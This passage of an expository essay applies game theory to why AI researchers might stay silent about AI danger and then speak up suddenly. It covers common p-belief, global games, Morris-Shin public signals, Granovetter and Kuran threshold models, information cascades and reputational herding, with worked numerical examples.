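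Common p-belief also has a shortcut, which uses p-evident events. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives a probability of at least p to its having happened. If two people each independently have a 95% chance of hearing an announcement, whoever hears it is 95% sure that the other did. "Both of us heard it" is then a 0.95-evident event, so when both hear the announcement, what it said is common 0.95-belief.

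In games with a finite number of players and actions, common p-belief is often an adequate substitute for common knowledge. An outcome that would be a strict equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs, meaning that anyone who deviated alone would be worse off, remains one under common p-belief for some p below 1. In the speaking-up game, p need only reach 0.6, and an announcement that people miss 5% of the time easily meets that threshold.

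This explains why the email game and the single message have such different outcomes. However many confirmations are sent in the email game, the flaw never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because whoever is waiting for a reply thinks the other probably did not receive the last message. The single message makes the flaw common 0.99-belief at once.

So Grace's objection holds against the strict definition, but a fairly reliable alarm can still work. Some of her objection remains, because the required level of p depends on the stakes. If Ana lost 38 instead of 3 by speaking alone, she would need to be 95% sure that Ben would speak too. Large groups also make coordination harder, but only if acting requires everyone. If twenty people each have a 95% chance of hearing an announcement, someone who hears it can be only 38% sure that all the others did. Common p-belief also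 doesn't explain how people came to agree on what an alarm means, which Grace asked as well.

Checking one layer of belief at a time can be misleading. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) constructs cases in which Ana is probably right about a fact, thinks Ben probably believes it, thinks he probably believes that she does, and so on without end. Yet the fact is never common p-belief, even for a p only slightly above one half. This is possible because a person can be 90% sure of each of two things without being 90% sure of both together. A survey with separate questions about each layer could therefore make a group look readier to act than it is.

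Small groups can reach common knowledge without any announcement. The encyclopedia describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people are each willing to act if at least three of the four do, but each knows the willingness only of the people they are connected to. If the connections form a square, each person knows that they and both their neighbors are willing, which makes three. But nobody acts, because nobody can be sure that their neighbors also know of enough willing people. If one of the four connections is moved so that three people form a triangle, those three have common knowledge that they are all willing, and they act.

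### Global games

The email game relies on automatic confirmations, which most people don't wait for. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found much the same effect in 1993 in a more ordinary setting, where each person has a slightly inaccurate impression of the payoff from acting. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) credits them with the name "global games" and notes later applications to bank runs and currency crises.

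Suppose speaking together is worth v to each person, and speaking alone is worth v − 5. The original game is the case v = 2. If v is common knowledge, people stay silent when it is below 0, since even speaking together would leave them worse off, and speak when it is above 5, since even speaking alone would leave them better off. When v is between 0 and 5, both silence and speech are equilibria.

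Now suppose each person sees v with a small private error. If Ana's estimate is just above 0, she thinks there is about an even chance that Ben's is below 0, in which case he will stay silent. She therefore gives him at most an even chance of speaking, which makes speaking worth at most v − 2.5 to her. That is negative, so she stays silent. Someone with a slightly higher estimate can then count on people like Ana to stay silent, and the same argument repeats for higher estimates up to 2.5. A matching argument works down from 5, because someone whose estimate is just below 5 gives Ben at least an even chance of speaking. The two arguments meet at 2.5, leaving one equilibrium, in which people speak if their estimate is above 2.5 and stay silent if it is below.

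At v = 2, both stay silent, even though both are almost certain that speaking together would benefit them and neither is wrong about what the other thinks. This supports the weaker version of the permission view, in which people can judge their peers correctly and still need a public signal.

The result also shows how the evidence view can explain sudden change. If evidence slowly raises v from 2.4 to 2.6, everyone goes from silence to speech at almost the same moment. A sudden burst of concern after modest news is therefore not good evidence that the news worked by giving people permission to speak.

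A public signal can undo the single equilibrium. Suppose a report that everyone has read gives v as y, and that people combine it with what they have seen privately. Let α be the precision of the report and β the precision of each private signal, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. If people speak only when their combined estimate is above some cutoff k, a person exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, which gives

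k = 5Φ(√γ (k − y)), with γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and here it gives the chance that the other person stays silent. When the curve on the right is steep enough, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the report puts v at 2 and private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Standard deviation of the report's error | Possible cutoffs |
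|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | about 0, 1.9 and 5 |

With the vague report, the only equilibrium has a cutoff above 2, so people whose estimates are close to 2 stay silent. With the precise report, they can settle on a cutoff near 0 and speak, or on a cutoff near 5 and stay silent. Each person's private signal is still twice as accurate as the precise report, but the report makes speaking possible because Ana now knows roughly what Ben's estimate is, and knows that he knows roughly what hers is.

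Precise public information lets people act together, but they may still not do so. They also need a reason to expect others to speak up rather than stay silent, such as the prior agreement that exists for fire alarms but not for AI.

Market prices can provide public information without any announcement. In their 2007 slides, Morris and Shin list them as one source that can restore multiple equilibria. They also acknowledge the criticism that it is unclear what the noisy signals in these models correspond to in real life, which makes it hard to argue about which signals are more precise. The same problem arises with AI, where nobody has measured how accurate a typical researcher's private impression is.

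### How much weight a public signal gets

Often the question is how much to do, such as how long to delay a release or how strongly to word a warning. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled choices of this kind. Let θ be the level of caution that the facts justify. Person i chooses a level aᵢ, wants it to be close to θ, and also wants it to be close to what others choose. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the second motive. The best choice is

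aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā)

where Eᵢ is what person i expects and ā is the average choice. Everyone sees a public signal y with precision α, and each person sees a private signal xᵢ with precision β. Bayes' rule gives person i's estimate of the facts:

Eᵢ(θ) = (αy + βxᵢ) / (α + β)

To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone puts a weight κ on their private signal and 1 − κ on the public one. Person i's best guess at anybody else's private signal is just Eᵢ(θ), so the average choice they expect is κEᵢ(θ) + (1 − κ)y. Putting this into the formula for the best choice gives

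aᵢ = (1 − r + rκ)Eᵢ(θ) + r(1 − κ)y

The private signal enters only through Eᵢ(θ), where its weight is β/(α + β). If person i is following the same rule as everybody else, then

κ = (1 − r + rκ)β / (α + β)

Solving this gives κ = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), and the public signal gets the remaining weight:

1 − κ = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium. When r = 0, the weight on the public signal is the ordinary Bayesian weight. If α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.8, the public signal is much less accurate than each private one, but people care a lot about matching each other's actions. Bayesian updating alone would give the public signal a weight of 0.20, but its equilibrium weight is 0.56.

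Suppose the facts justify a caution level of 5, but a public report puts it at 7. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so people's estimates average 5.4, while their choices average 6.1. People act more cautiously than they think the facts warrant, and each is right to, given what the others are doing. If the report puts the level at 3 instead, their estimates average 4.6 and their choices 3.9. A reassuring public consensus can therefore make people act more calmly than they feel, just as a public warning can make them act more alarmed.

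This effect again comes from beliefs about beliefs. When Ana estimates the facts, she gives her private signal a weight of 0.8. When she estimates the average of other people's estimates, the weight falls to 0.64, because she knows they haven't seen her signal. At the next level it is 0.51, and it keeps shrinking toward zero with each further level. The public signal gains the weight that her private signal loses, so the more she cares about matching others, the more she relies on the public signal.

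Morris and Shin's 1996 survey gives an extreme example in which two people want to meet on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both would prefer to meet at the bar if it is dry and at the restaurant if it is wet, but each person's choice of spot affects their own payoff only through the distance between them. One sees the weather, and the other has a very accurate forecast. If it is dry, the first moves slightly toward the restaurant in case the forecast was wrong. The second moves a little to match, and this continues until they choose the same spot whatever the weather. If they could choose only the two ends, a good forecast would be enough for them to meet at the right one. This is a reason to keep alarms crude. People can coordinate on "leave" or "stay" with imperfect common knowledge, while a finely graded scale of precautions would require much closer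 to full common knowledge.

### Can a public signal do harm?

Since people give a public signal more weight than its accuracy deserves, its errors mislead everyone at once. Morris and Shin measure the social loss by the average squared distance between people's choices and θ. Its expected value is

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

With β = 4 and r = 0.8, this gives:

| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
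| No public signal | 0.25 |
| Public signal with α = 1, given its Bayesian weight | 0.20 |
| Public signal with α = 1, given its equilibrium weight | 0.36 |
| Public signal with α = 4, given its equilibrium weight | 0.18 |

The weak public signal contains useful information that would help people if they could ignore one another. Because they can't, it leaves them worse off. Morris and Shin add that if private information takes effort or money to gather, people who expect to give it little weight will gather less of it.

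Many readers, including *The Economist*, took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model mostly supports openness. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, so a more precise public signal can do harm only if the variance of its error is over eight times that of a private one. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data than any private forecaster. In the example, α/β is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.12, so a more precise public signal would help.

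Publishing a public signal is better than publishing none if α is greater than β(2r − 1), which is 2.4 in the example. A signal with α = 1 does not meet this condition, but one as precise as a single private signal always does. Svensson pointed out that some public information always exists anyway.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions. They noted that the hurdle is high when r is close to 1, and that whether a particular signal clears it is an empirical matter. For AI, this probably varies from signal to signal. A careful evaluation by a well-funded institute may well be more accurate than one researcher's impression. An alarming anecdote may be much less accurate than what insiders already know, yet they might all still react to it.

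They also raised a problem that applies to any field with a strong conventional wisdom. Suppose everyone's private signals share an error. A public body can announce its best estimate, which draws partly on a source containing the same error, or it can announce only what it learned from a noisier but independent source. In one version of their example, the best estimate has half the error variance of the independent one, but the expected loss is 0.39 if the body announces the best estimate and 0.35 if it announces the independent one. That version assumes the body's source contains twice as much of the shared error as a private signal does. Svensson thought equal amounts more sensible, and in that case announcing the best estimate is better. Still, if AI researchers had all absorbed the same mistaken assumption, a poll of them would measure their opinions accurately and could entrench the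 mistake.

The welfare result is also limited because the 2002 model gives matching other people no value to society, since one person's gain from it is another's loss. In the speaking-up game, both people are better off if they speak together. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that models that count differences between people's choices as harmful or beneficial to society reach different conclusions about public information. The warning about overreaction therefore matters more for how strongly people respond than for whether worried people should find each other.

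### When one person's action replaces another's

*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms for a broader class of models that complementarity makes people's actions more sensitive to public information. Morris and Shin's 2002 paper shows the opposite for strategic substitutes, where each person gains less from acting when others act. People then give extra weight to their private information because they want to avoid doing what everyone else does. If α = 1, β = 4 and the motive to differ is as strong as the earlier motive to conform, the public signal's share of the total weight falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

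A small change to the speaking-up game shows how a warning could keep people quiet. Suppose one complaint is enough to get the flaw fixed. The fix is worth 2 to each person, and complaining lowers the complainer's payoff by 1. Ana then gets 1 by speaking, whatever Ben does, and an expected 2q by staying silent, where q is the probability she assigns to Ben speaking. She should therefore speak only if q is below 0.5. The announcement that raised q from 0.4 to 0.9 made her speak in the first game, but here it makes her stay silent because she expects Ben to complain.

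Darley and Latané's seizure experiment looks more like the second game, since one person calling for help was enough. Many decisions about AI are hard to classify. Employees who fear retaliation are safer if others speak up too, which makes speaking up a complement, but a regulator may need only one good whistleblower. An AI company may find it easier to slow down if its rivals do too, because it loses less ground. But it may also see their slowdown as a chance to get ahead, in which case a public signal that they are about to be cautious would give it a reason to speed up.

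## Threshold models of sudden shifts in expressed concern

Ana and Ben faced the same payoffs, so the same news could prompt them both to act. In real groups, some people will speak up almost alone, while others wait until many have spoken. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that these differences can determine what a group does, even if its average opinion stays the same. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

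### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

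If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter thought newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

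r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with a mean of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

Chance can matter as much as the spread of thresholds. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, though all come from the same population.

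So you can't infer a group's average opinion from its behavior. In a quiet research field, one more person speaking up might be enough to start an outcry, and an outcry might happen even if the field is no more worried than it was a year earlier.

### Private and public preferences

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, proposed an explanation for them. A private preference is the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference is the position they express. Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads someone to express a view they don't hold.

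Let x be how much a person privately wants a change of government, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. They compare two sums:

- Backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- Backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards that each side offers, which grow with that side's support, and N is the satisfaction of saying something close to what one believes. If we assume for simplicity that each rises one for one with the number in its brackets, the person switches when S is above 1 − x. Somebody with x = 0.7 therefore switches if they expect more than 30% of people to side with the opposition.

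If loyalty to the government becomes twice as rewarding, the condition becomes S > 1 − 2x/3, and the same person waits for 53% of the population. Even a person with the strongest possible desire for change (x = 1) now waits for a third. Kuran therefore held that a shift in private opinion can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself. This conclusion holds only if reputational pressure is strong enough to silence even the most committed people, which it won't always be.

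The sums also leave out the benefit of changing the government, because one citizen has negligible influence on that. This omission is reasonable for a country, but less so for a small team deciding whether to release an AI system, where one objection might change the decision.

Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. Everyone can see public preferences, but each person knows only their own private preferences and perhaps those of a few friends. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were still trying to find him somewhere to live after April, when his permission to stay in France would run out.

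The same events look inevitable afterwards, because people reveal grievances they had hidden and historians use those grievances to explain what happened. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extended the theory to the East European revolutions of 1989, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. It predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world, a prediction that gave Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) its title.

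### Ten researchers

Suppose ten AI researchers work in the same group. Eight are privately worried about what they are building, and each would say so openly once a certain number of others had. These thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The other two researchers aren't worried and would never say they were. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody speaks, and the group can stay silent for years.

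**A respected colleague speaks.** If one worried researcher blurts out a concern at lunch, nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to hear at least two others first. But suppose the person with threshold 6 is Dana, whom the others admire so much that they count her voice as two. Granovetter similarly counted friends double, and Kuran gave a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region. Dana accepts a job elsewhere, stops caring what the group thinks of her, and says she is worried. The two people with threshold 2 join her, bringing the count to four. The people with thresholds 3 and 4 follow, then the two with threshold 5, and finally the one with threshold 7. All eight have now spoken without anyone needing to change their private opinion.

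**Someone publishes an anonymous poll** showing that eight of the ten are worried. If thresholds count only people who have already spoken, the poll has no effect, since nobody has. In Kuran's version, thresholds count the people you expect to speak. If the poll leads each researcher to expect five others to speak, six do so at once, and the last two worried people follow. If each expects only four others, four people speak and the rest wait. One of those four wanted four companions and has only three. If people can take back what they said, that person does so, then the next, until the group is silent again. As with the five colleagues, none of this happens unless the poll is public.

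Suppose a worrying test result makes each of the eight willing to speak with one fewer companion, so that their thresholds become 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. Nobody speaks yet, but one stray remark at lunch from any of them would now lead all the others to speak. If a further result lowers each threshold by one more, two people will speak unprompted and the other six will follow.

| What happens | Number who end up speaking |
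|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An ordinary colleague speaks | 1 |
| Dana speaks | 8 |
| A poll leads each to expect four others | 4, or 0 if people can retract |
| A poll leads each to expect five others | 8 |
| Evidence lowers thresholds by one | 0 |
| Evidence lowers thresholds by one, then an ordinary colleague speaks | 8 |
| Evidence lowers thresholds by two | 8 |

The stray remark sets off the outcry, but the same remark would have had no effect before the test result. So, as in the global game, a sudden outcry doesn't show that people had been waiting for permission to speak.

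A credible promise not to punish anyone for speaking could also lower every threshold by one, with the same result. Kuran thought that reduced repression helped set off the French and Iranian revolutions. So even a complete record of who spoke and when would not show whether people spoke because they had come to see the danger as greater or because the social penalty had fallen.

### Fitting the model afterwards

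The most serious objection to threshold models is that they can explain any outcome after the fact. If a group stays silent, a modeler can infer a gap in its thresholds, and if it erupts, an unbroken chain. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, cites the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump as movements that hidden preferences made hard to foresee. The idea may fit all of these because it is deep, but it may also just be hard to prove wrong. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) notes that Susanne Lohmann also used threshold ideas to explain the 1989 uprisings. Her work on the Leipzig demonstrations at least tied those ideas to detailed evidence from one city.

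Granovetter recognized that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act, because they are dispositions, and he called it "tautological" to infer them from the order in which people acted. He also said the model would be useless for a group where nearly everyone has a threshold of 0% or 100%, because hardly anybody's behavior would depend on other people's. If most AI researchers would speak or stay silent regardless of what others do, we should not expect a cascade.

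Granovetter reported one attempt at a real test of the model, David Dozier's study of when women in 23 Korean villages began using family planning. In 18 of the villages, Dozier measured how well women's characteristics predicted their thresholds, which he inferred from the order of adoption. He then used those characteristics to predict thresholds, and from them the level of adoption, in the other five villages. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but when they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter urged caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

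This suggests that the model can make real predictions, but only from good information about individuals. For AI, that would mean asking researchers in advance how many colleagues would have to speak before they did, and most people have probably never thought about it. Lustick and Miodownik's *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* uses simulations to examine when Kuran's cascades become more or less likely, but simulations can't replace information about individuals, because someone has to supply the thresholds.

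Testimony after the event is also a weak substitute because, on Kuran's theory, people benefit from claiming that they always opposed the old government once a revolution has won. Kuran's evidence that many Iranians privately resented joining the Shah's party comes from accounts given after the Shah fell, and he warned in a note that former officials had a strong incentive to say such things. The same would apply to AI researchers who said, after worry had become respectable, that they had been worried all along. To show that they had been hiding their concern, someone would need to have recorded their private views beforehand.

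Even accurate thresholds would not prove the permission view, because a threshold describes what people do, not why they do it. Granovetter's examples include a diner in a strange town who avoids an empty restaurant because it is probably bad, and a person who repeats a rumor only after hearing it from several people. Both treat other people's behavior as evidence. A researcher who waits for five colleagues to speak first might be afraid of looking foolish, or might think that five colleagues are unlikely to be wrong.

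### Cascades that few people believe in

In the model, people can join a cascade without agreeing with it. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right and didn't particularly want to do it. But none could admit this without losing status, so they stole cars together.

Something similar could happen among the ten researchers. Suppose the two calm ones would each profess worry once eight others had. After Dana speaks, all ten say they are worried, and an outsider sees unanimous alarm even though two of them are pretending. With other thresholds, two frightened people could lead eight calm ones to profess worry. A policymaker could learn no more about private opinion from the resulting alarm than from the earlier silence, and anyone who doubted the alarm would now have a reason to keep quiet. Kuran made a related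 argument that revolutionary governments persecute their own supporters partly because they know that many of them joined without conviction and could desert just as fast.

A public signal can also fail because too few people are worried. Suppose only three of the ten researchers are worried, with thresholds of 2, 2 and 3, and the other seven would never speak. The person with threshold 3 needs three companions but can have at most two, and so drops out. The other two then have one companion each when they need two. No poll or announcement can keep all three speaking, however many others it leads them to expect. Kuran likewise describes a case in which no jump in expected support, however large, can start a revolution.

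Concern about AI may also fade if people in the field hide it for long enough. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's book of that name, explains that private opinion eventually turns against ideas that are unwelcome in public, because people who never hear an idea may stop thinking of it.

A shift is more likely in a large group, because someone is likely to speak up before their threshold is met. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran Granovetter's simulation with a bell curve of thresholds at its tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the simulated groups of 100, and the rest stalled. When people occasionally acted against their thresholds, about 3% of the time on average, participation reached 100% within 25 rounds. Groups of ten remained almost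 as unpredictable as they were when people followed their thresholds exactly.

If this carries over to AI, a small team could stay silent by bad luck, but a field of thousands of people who were privately worried and fairly willing to speak would probably have started speaking up by chance. Long silence in a large field would then be some evidence that few people were worried or that their thresholds for speaking were high. However, the simulations assume that everyone can see what everyone else does, and people in one laboratory may never hear a remark made in another.

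### Sudden or gradual

In Grace's account of people who smell something odd, each remark makes a slightly more worried one acceptable, so alarm grows gradually. This seems to conflict with Kuran's account, in which groups stay calm and then erupt. The accounts differ partly because the threshold model offers only two options, to act or not, while real people can do something less risky first. A researcher who would never be the first to call a project dangerous might still be the first to ask whether a test result looks strange, and the answers would show who else was uneasy. Small steps like this can fill gaps between people's thresholds, so concern is less likely to stop spreading in a group where people can hint.

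A threshold cascade can also be slow. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, people join one at a time. If each took a month to notice the previous person and respond, the process would last more than eight years, and it would look like steadily growing concern. Kuran acknowledged that many social conflicts come into the open gradually.

The accounts differ in what they predict before a sudden shift. If Grace is right, close observers should hear questions and half-jokes becoming more common well before open alarm. If Kuran is right, there may be very little to hear. A group that punishes even mild questions is closer to Kuran's case, because nobody in it has a safe way to find out what the others think.

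## Information cascades and reputational herding among experts

Experts can stay silent together without misjudging one another. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. In reputational herding, they copy others because being wrong alone damages their reputation more than being wrong together. Neither is pluralistic ignorance, and a public announcement of what everyone thinks may do little about either.

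### Copying people who may know something

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model of information cascades. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose AI researchers decide one after another whether to drop their current work and deal with a possible danger. Before anyone considers the evidence, the danger has a 50% chance of being real, and acting is worthwhile if the chance is above 50%. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers did, but not their evidence.

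1. The first researcher follows their own evidence.
2. The second can infer that evidence from the first one's choice. If the second has matching evidence, they make the same choice. If not, the two pieces cancel out and the second tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both carry on as normal, so does the third, even with worrying evidence. The first must have had reassuring evidence and the second probably did, which together outweigh what the third has.
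4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have carried on regardless. So the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh.

Suppose the danger is real. The first researcher has reassuring evidence 30% of the time. The second then also carries on as normal 65% of the time, either because of reassuring evidence (30%) or because of worrying evidence and an unlucky coin toss (35%). So the first two start a wrong cascade with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and a right one with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. Otherwise the process restarts, so the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is

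0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247

or about one in four. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching any number of colleagues barely helps. If 101 researchers each voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The group has plenty of evidence, but people stop revealing it almost at once. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.04%.

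A group makes more mistakes when its first member to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first researcher's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is slightly less reliable, everyone copies the first and the group is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this problem. Scientific panels often let the most famous people speak first.

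### How little it takes to break a cascade

Once a cascade of inaction has started, a researcher with worrying evidence puts the chance that the danger is real at 43%, one with reassuring evidence puts it at 12%, and neither acts. The three-thousandth researcher is in the same position as the third, because the choices in between added no evidence.

Now someone publishes a report that points to danger. To lift that 43% above one half, the report needs to be right only about 57% of the time. That makes it weaker than any one researcher's private evidence. The next researcher with worrying evidence then acts, and people's choices start to reveal their evidence again. If the danger is real and the report is as reliable as one researcher's evidence, the group ends up acting 62% of the time.

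In a cascade, as in the global game, news can cause a sudden change without making anything less embarrassing, which supports the evidence view. In Kuran's model, where social penalties keep people in line, a small shock matters only if the group happens to be near a tipping point, whereas cascades normally leave groups near one.

For the same reason, a steady flow of public news should break a mistaken cascade. The 1992 paper gives an example with 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public news, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% with an average of one public signal and 98% with an average of ten. AI researchers have had many public surprises since AlphaGo, so if the danger is real, it is hard to explain calm that lasted through all of them as a mistaken cascade. Yudkowsky could reply that each surprise was so open to dispute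 that it carried hardly any information.

A poll can also break a cascade, but only if the answers reveal what evidence people have. If pollsters ask whether it is time to act, everyone says no and nobody learns anything. If they ask for probabilities, the answers cluster at 12% and 43%, and readers can count how many people have worrying evidence. So even a poll of opinions can work purely as evidence, though it looks like a way of giving people permission.

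The model is a poor fit for some of what AI experts do. In the model, people see one another's choices but not their reasons, whereas researchers publish papers, argue and give dates. According to the 2021 review, when people can choose from a continuous range, such as a date or a probability, their choices usually keep revealing what they know, so no cascade forms. Banerjee's version is an exception, because people in it gain only from being exactly right. Cascades are therefore more plausible for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a letter or change fields, than for opinions that people debate in detail. In an experiment cited in the review, professional traders in Chicago did follow other people's mistakes over their own information.

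### Being wrong in company

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments because they care about their reputations in the labor market. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe the model in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Two managers decide in turn, and neither they nor their employers know whether either manager is able. Able managers receive real evidence, while the others receive noise. Two able managers see the same evidence, which can mislead them both.

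Replace the managers with two AI experts, each with an even chance of being able. Let an able expert's evidence be right 80% of the time and the noise 50% of the time, and suppose AGI is as likely to be near as far. The first expert gives an honest opinion. If observers think the second is being honest too, then once the truth is out they will give these probabilities that the second expert is able:

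| | Second expert was right | Second expert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

The second expert loses four percentage points of reputation if both experts are wrong, but 37 if only the second is wrong. An expert whose evidence conflicts with the first opinion has an even chance of being right, so their reputation will average 33% if they disagree and about 56% if they agree. The second expert therefore agrees whatever the evidence. Observers who realize this will learn nothing from the agreement and leave the expert's reputation at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

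Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." The maxim is slightly too strong in this example, where being right alone beats being wrong together by 53% to 46%.

Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required able experts' errors to be correlated. If able experts made independent errors, the second expert's reputation would depend only on being right. That reputation would average 45% whichever opinion the second expert gave, so they would have no reason to copy the first.

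In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding requires correlated errors only in a special case, though such errors do strengthen it. Suppose everyone starts out 60% sure that AGI is far off, and the first expert says that it is. A second expert with contrary evidence is still 60% sure that it is far off, and agrees with the first because that gives the best chance of being right.

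Correlated errors matter more when experts know something about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that an expert who has private reasons to be 60% sure of their own ability, when others think the chance is 50%, would dissent if able experts' errors were independent but not if they were shared. At 70%, the expert would dissent either way. Shared errors seem likely in AI, where most researchers learn the same methods and read the same papers. If so, the first to dissent should be experts with good reason to be confident in their ability.

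The public record loosely fits this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with Yann LeCun's view that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero. All three are eminent enough to disagree in public, so their disagreement is little evidence that their students would feel free to do the same. Even eminence may not prevent herding. Devenow and Welch cite a study in which investment newsletters with high reputations but low ability were more likely to follow the market leader.

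Their review also describes how banks in New England put off setting aside more money for bad loans for many quarters while losses mounted. After the Bank of New England did it, almost every other bank followed immediately. This looks like banks hiding what they knew until another bank went first, but Devenow and Welch also list banks' write-downs among the things that cascades may explain, since one bank's admission is evidence about other banks' loans.

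### What people privately believe

| Reason for silence | Private belief | Belief about colleagues | What could end the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Worried | Wrongly thinks they are calm | Learning that others are worried |
| Information cascade | Thinks acting isn't justified | Can be accurate | Modest public evidence |
| Reputational herding | May be worried | Can be accurate | Company, or a way to speak anonymously |
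| Unconvinced | Not worried | Can be accurate | Evidence strong enough to persuade them |

The simplest explanation, in the last row, is that experts who have seen the same evidence may independently conclude that there is little to worry about. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this kind of agreement "spurious herding", and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding by looking at what people do. In finance, this is partly because researchers rarely have data on what investors privately expect. Researchers can at least survey AI experts about their private expectations.

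The table simplifies what people privately believe in the two models. People in a cascade are sincere, but those with worrying evidence still think there is a 43% chance of danger. They do nothing because the model treats a needless precaution as being as bad as a missed danger. If a 10% chance were enough to justify acting, everyone in the example would act from the start. A cascade of inaction about a possible catastrophe therefore requires people who started with a low estimate of the danger or who think that acting has serious drawbacks or is useless. Experts who herd may not be convinced of the opposite of what they say. In the two-expert example, an expert who hides contrary evidence thinks the odds are even.

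### The conference panel

Both mechanisms could explain Yudkowsky's conference panel, where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off and then hesitated to name anything AI could not do within two years. The two eventual answers were a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems at the time scored 50% to 60% on the schemas, and the panelist who gave that answer felt confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a paper reported about 70%.

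If the panelists had been in a cascade, each would have been relying on the others' confidence about the distant future. The two-year question gave them nobody to copy, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and found that they knew little.

Reputational herding explains the contrast differently. People can check a two-year forecast while they still remember who made it. If nobody will learn the truth about a longer forecast for decades, observers can judge an expert only by whether he agrees with the others. In the two-expert example, they would rate an expert who agreed at 60% and one who disagreed at 33%, and the dissenter could not hope to be proved right. Yudkowsky's own explanation was similar. He thought the panelists had said what was socially desirable, to reduce hype and win applause. He also joked that they knew Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and might have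 his company do whatever they named.

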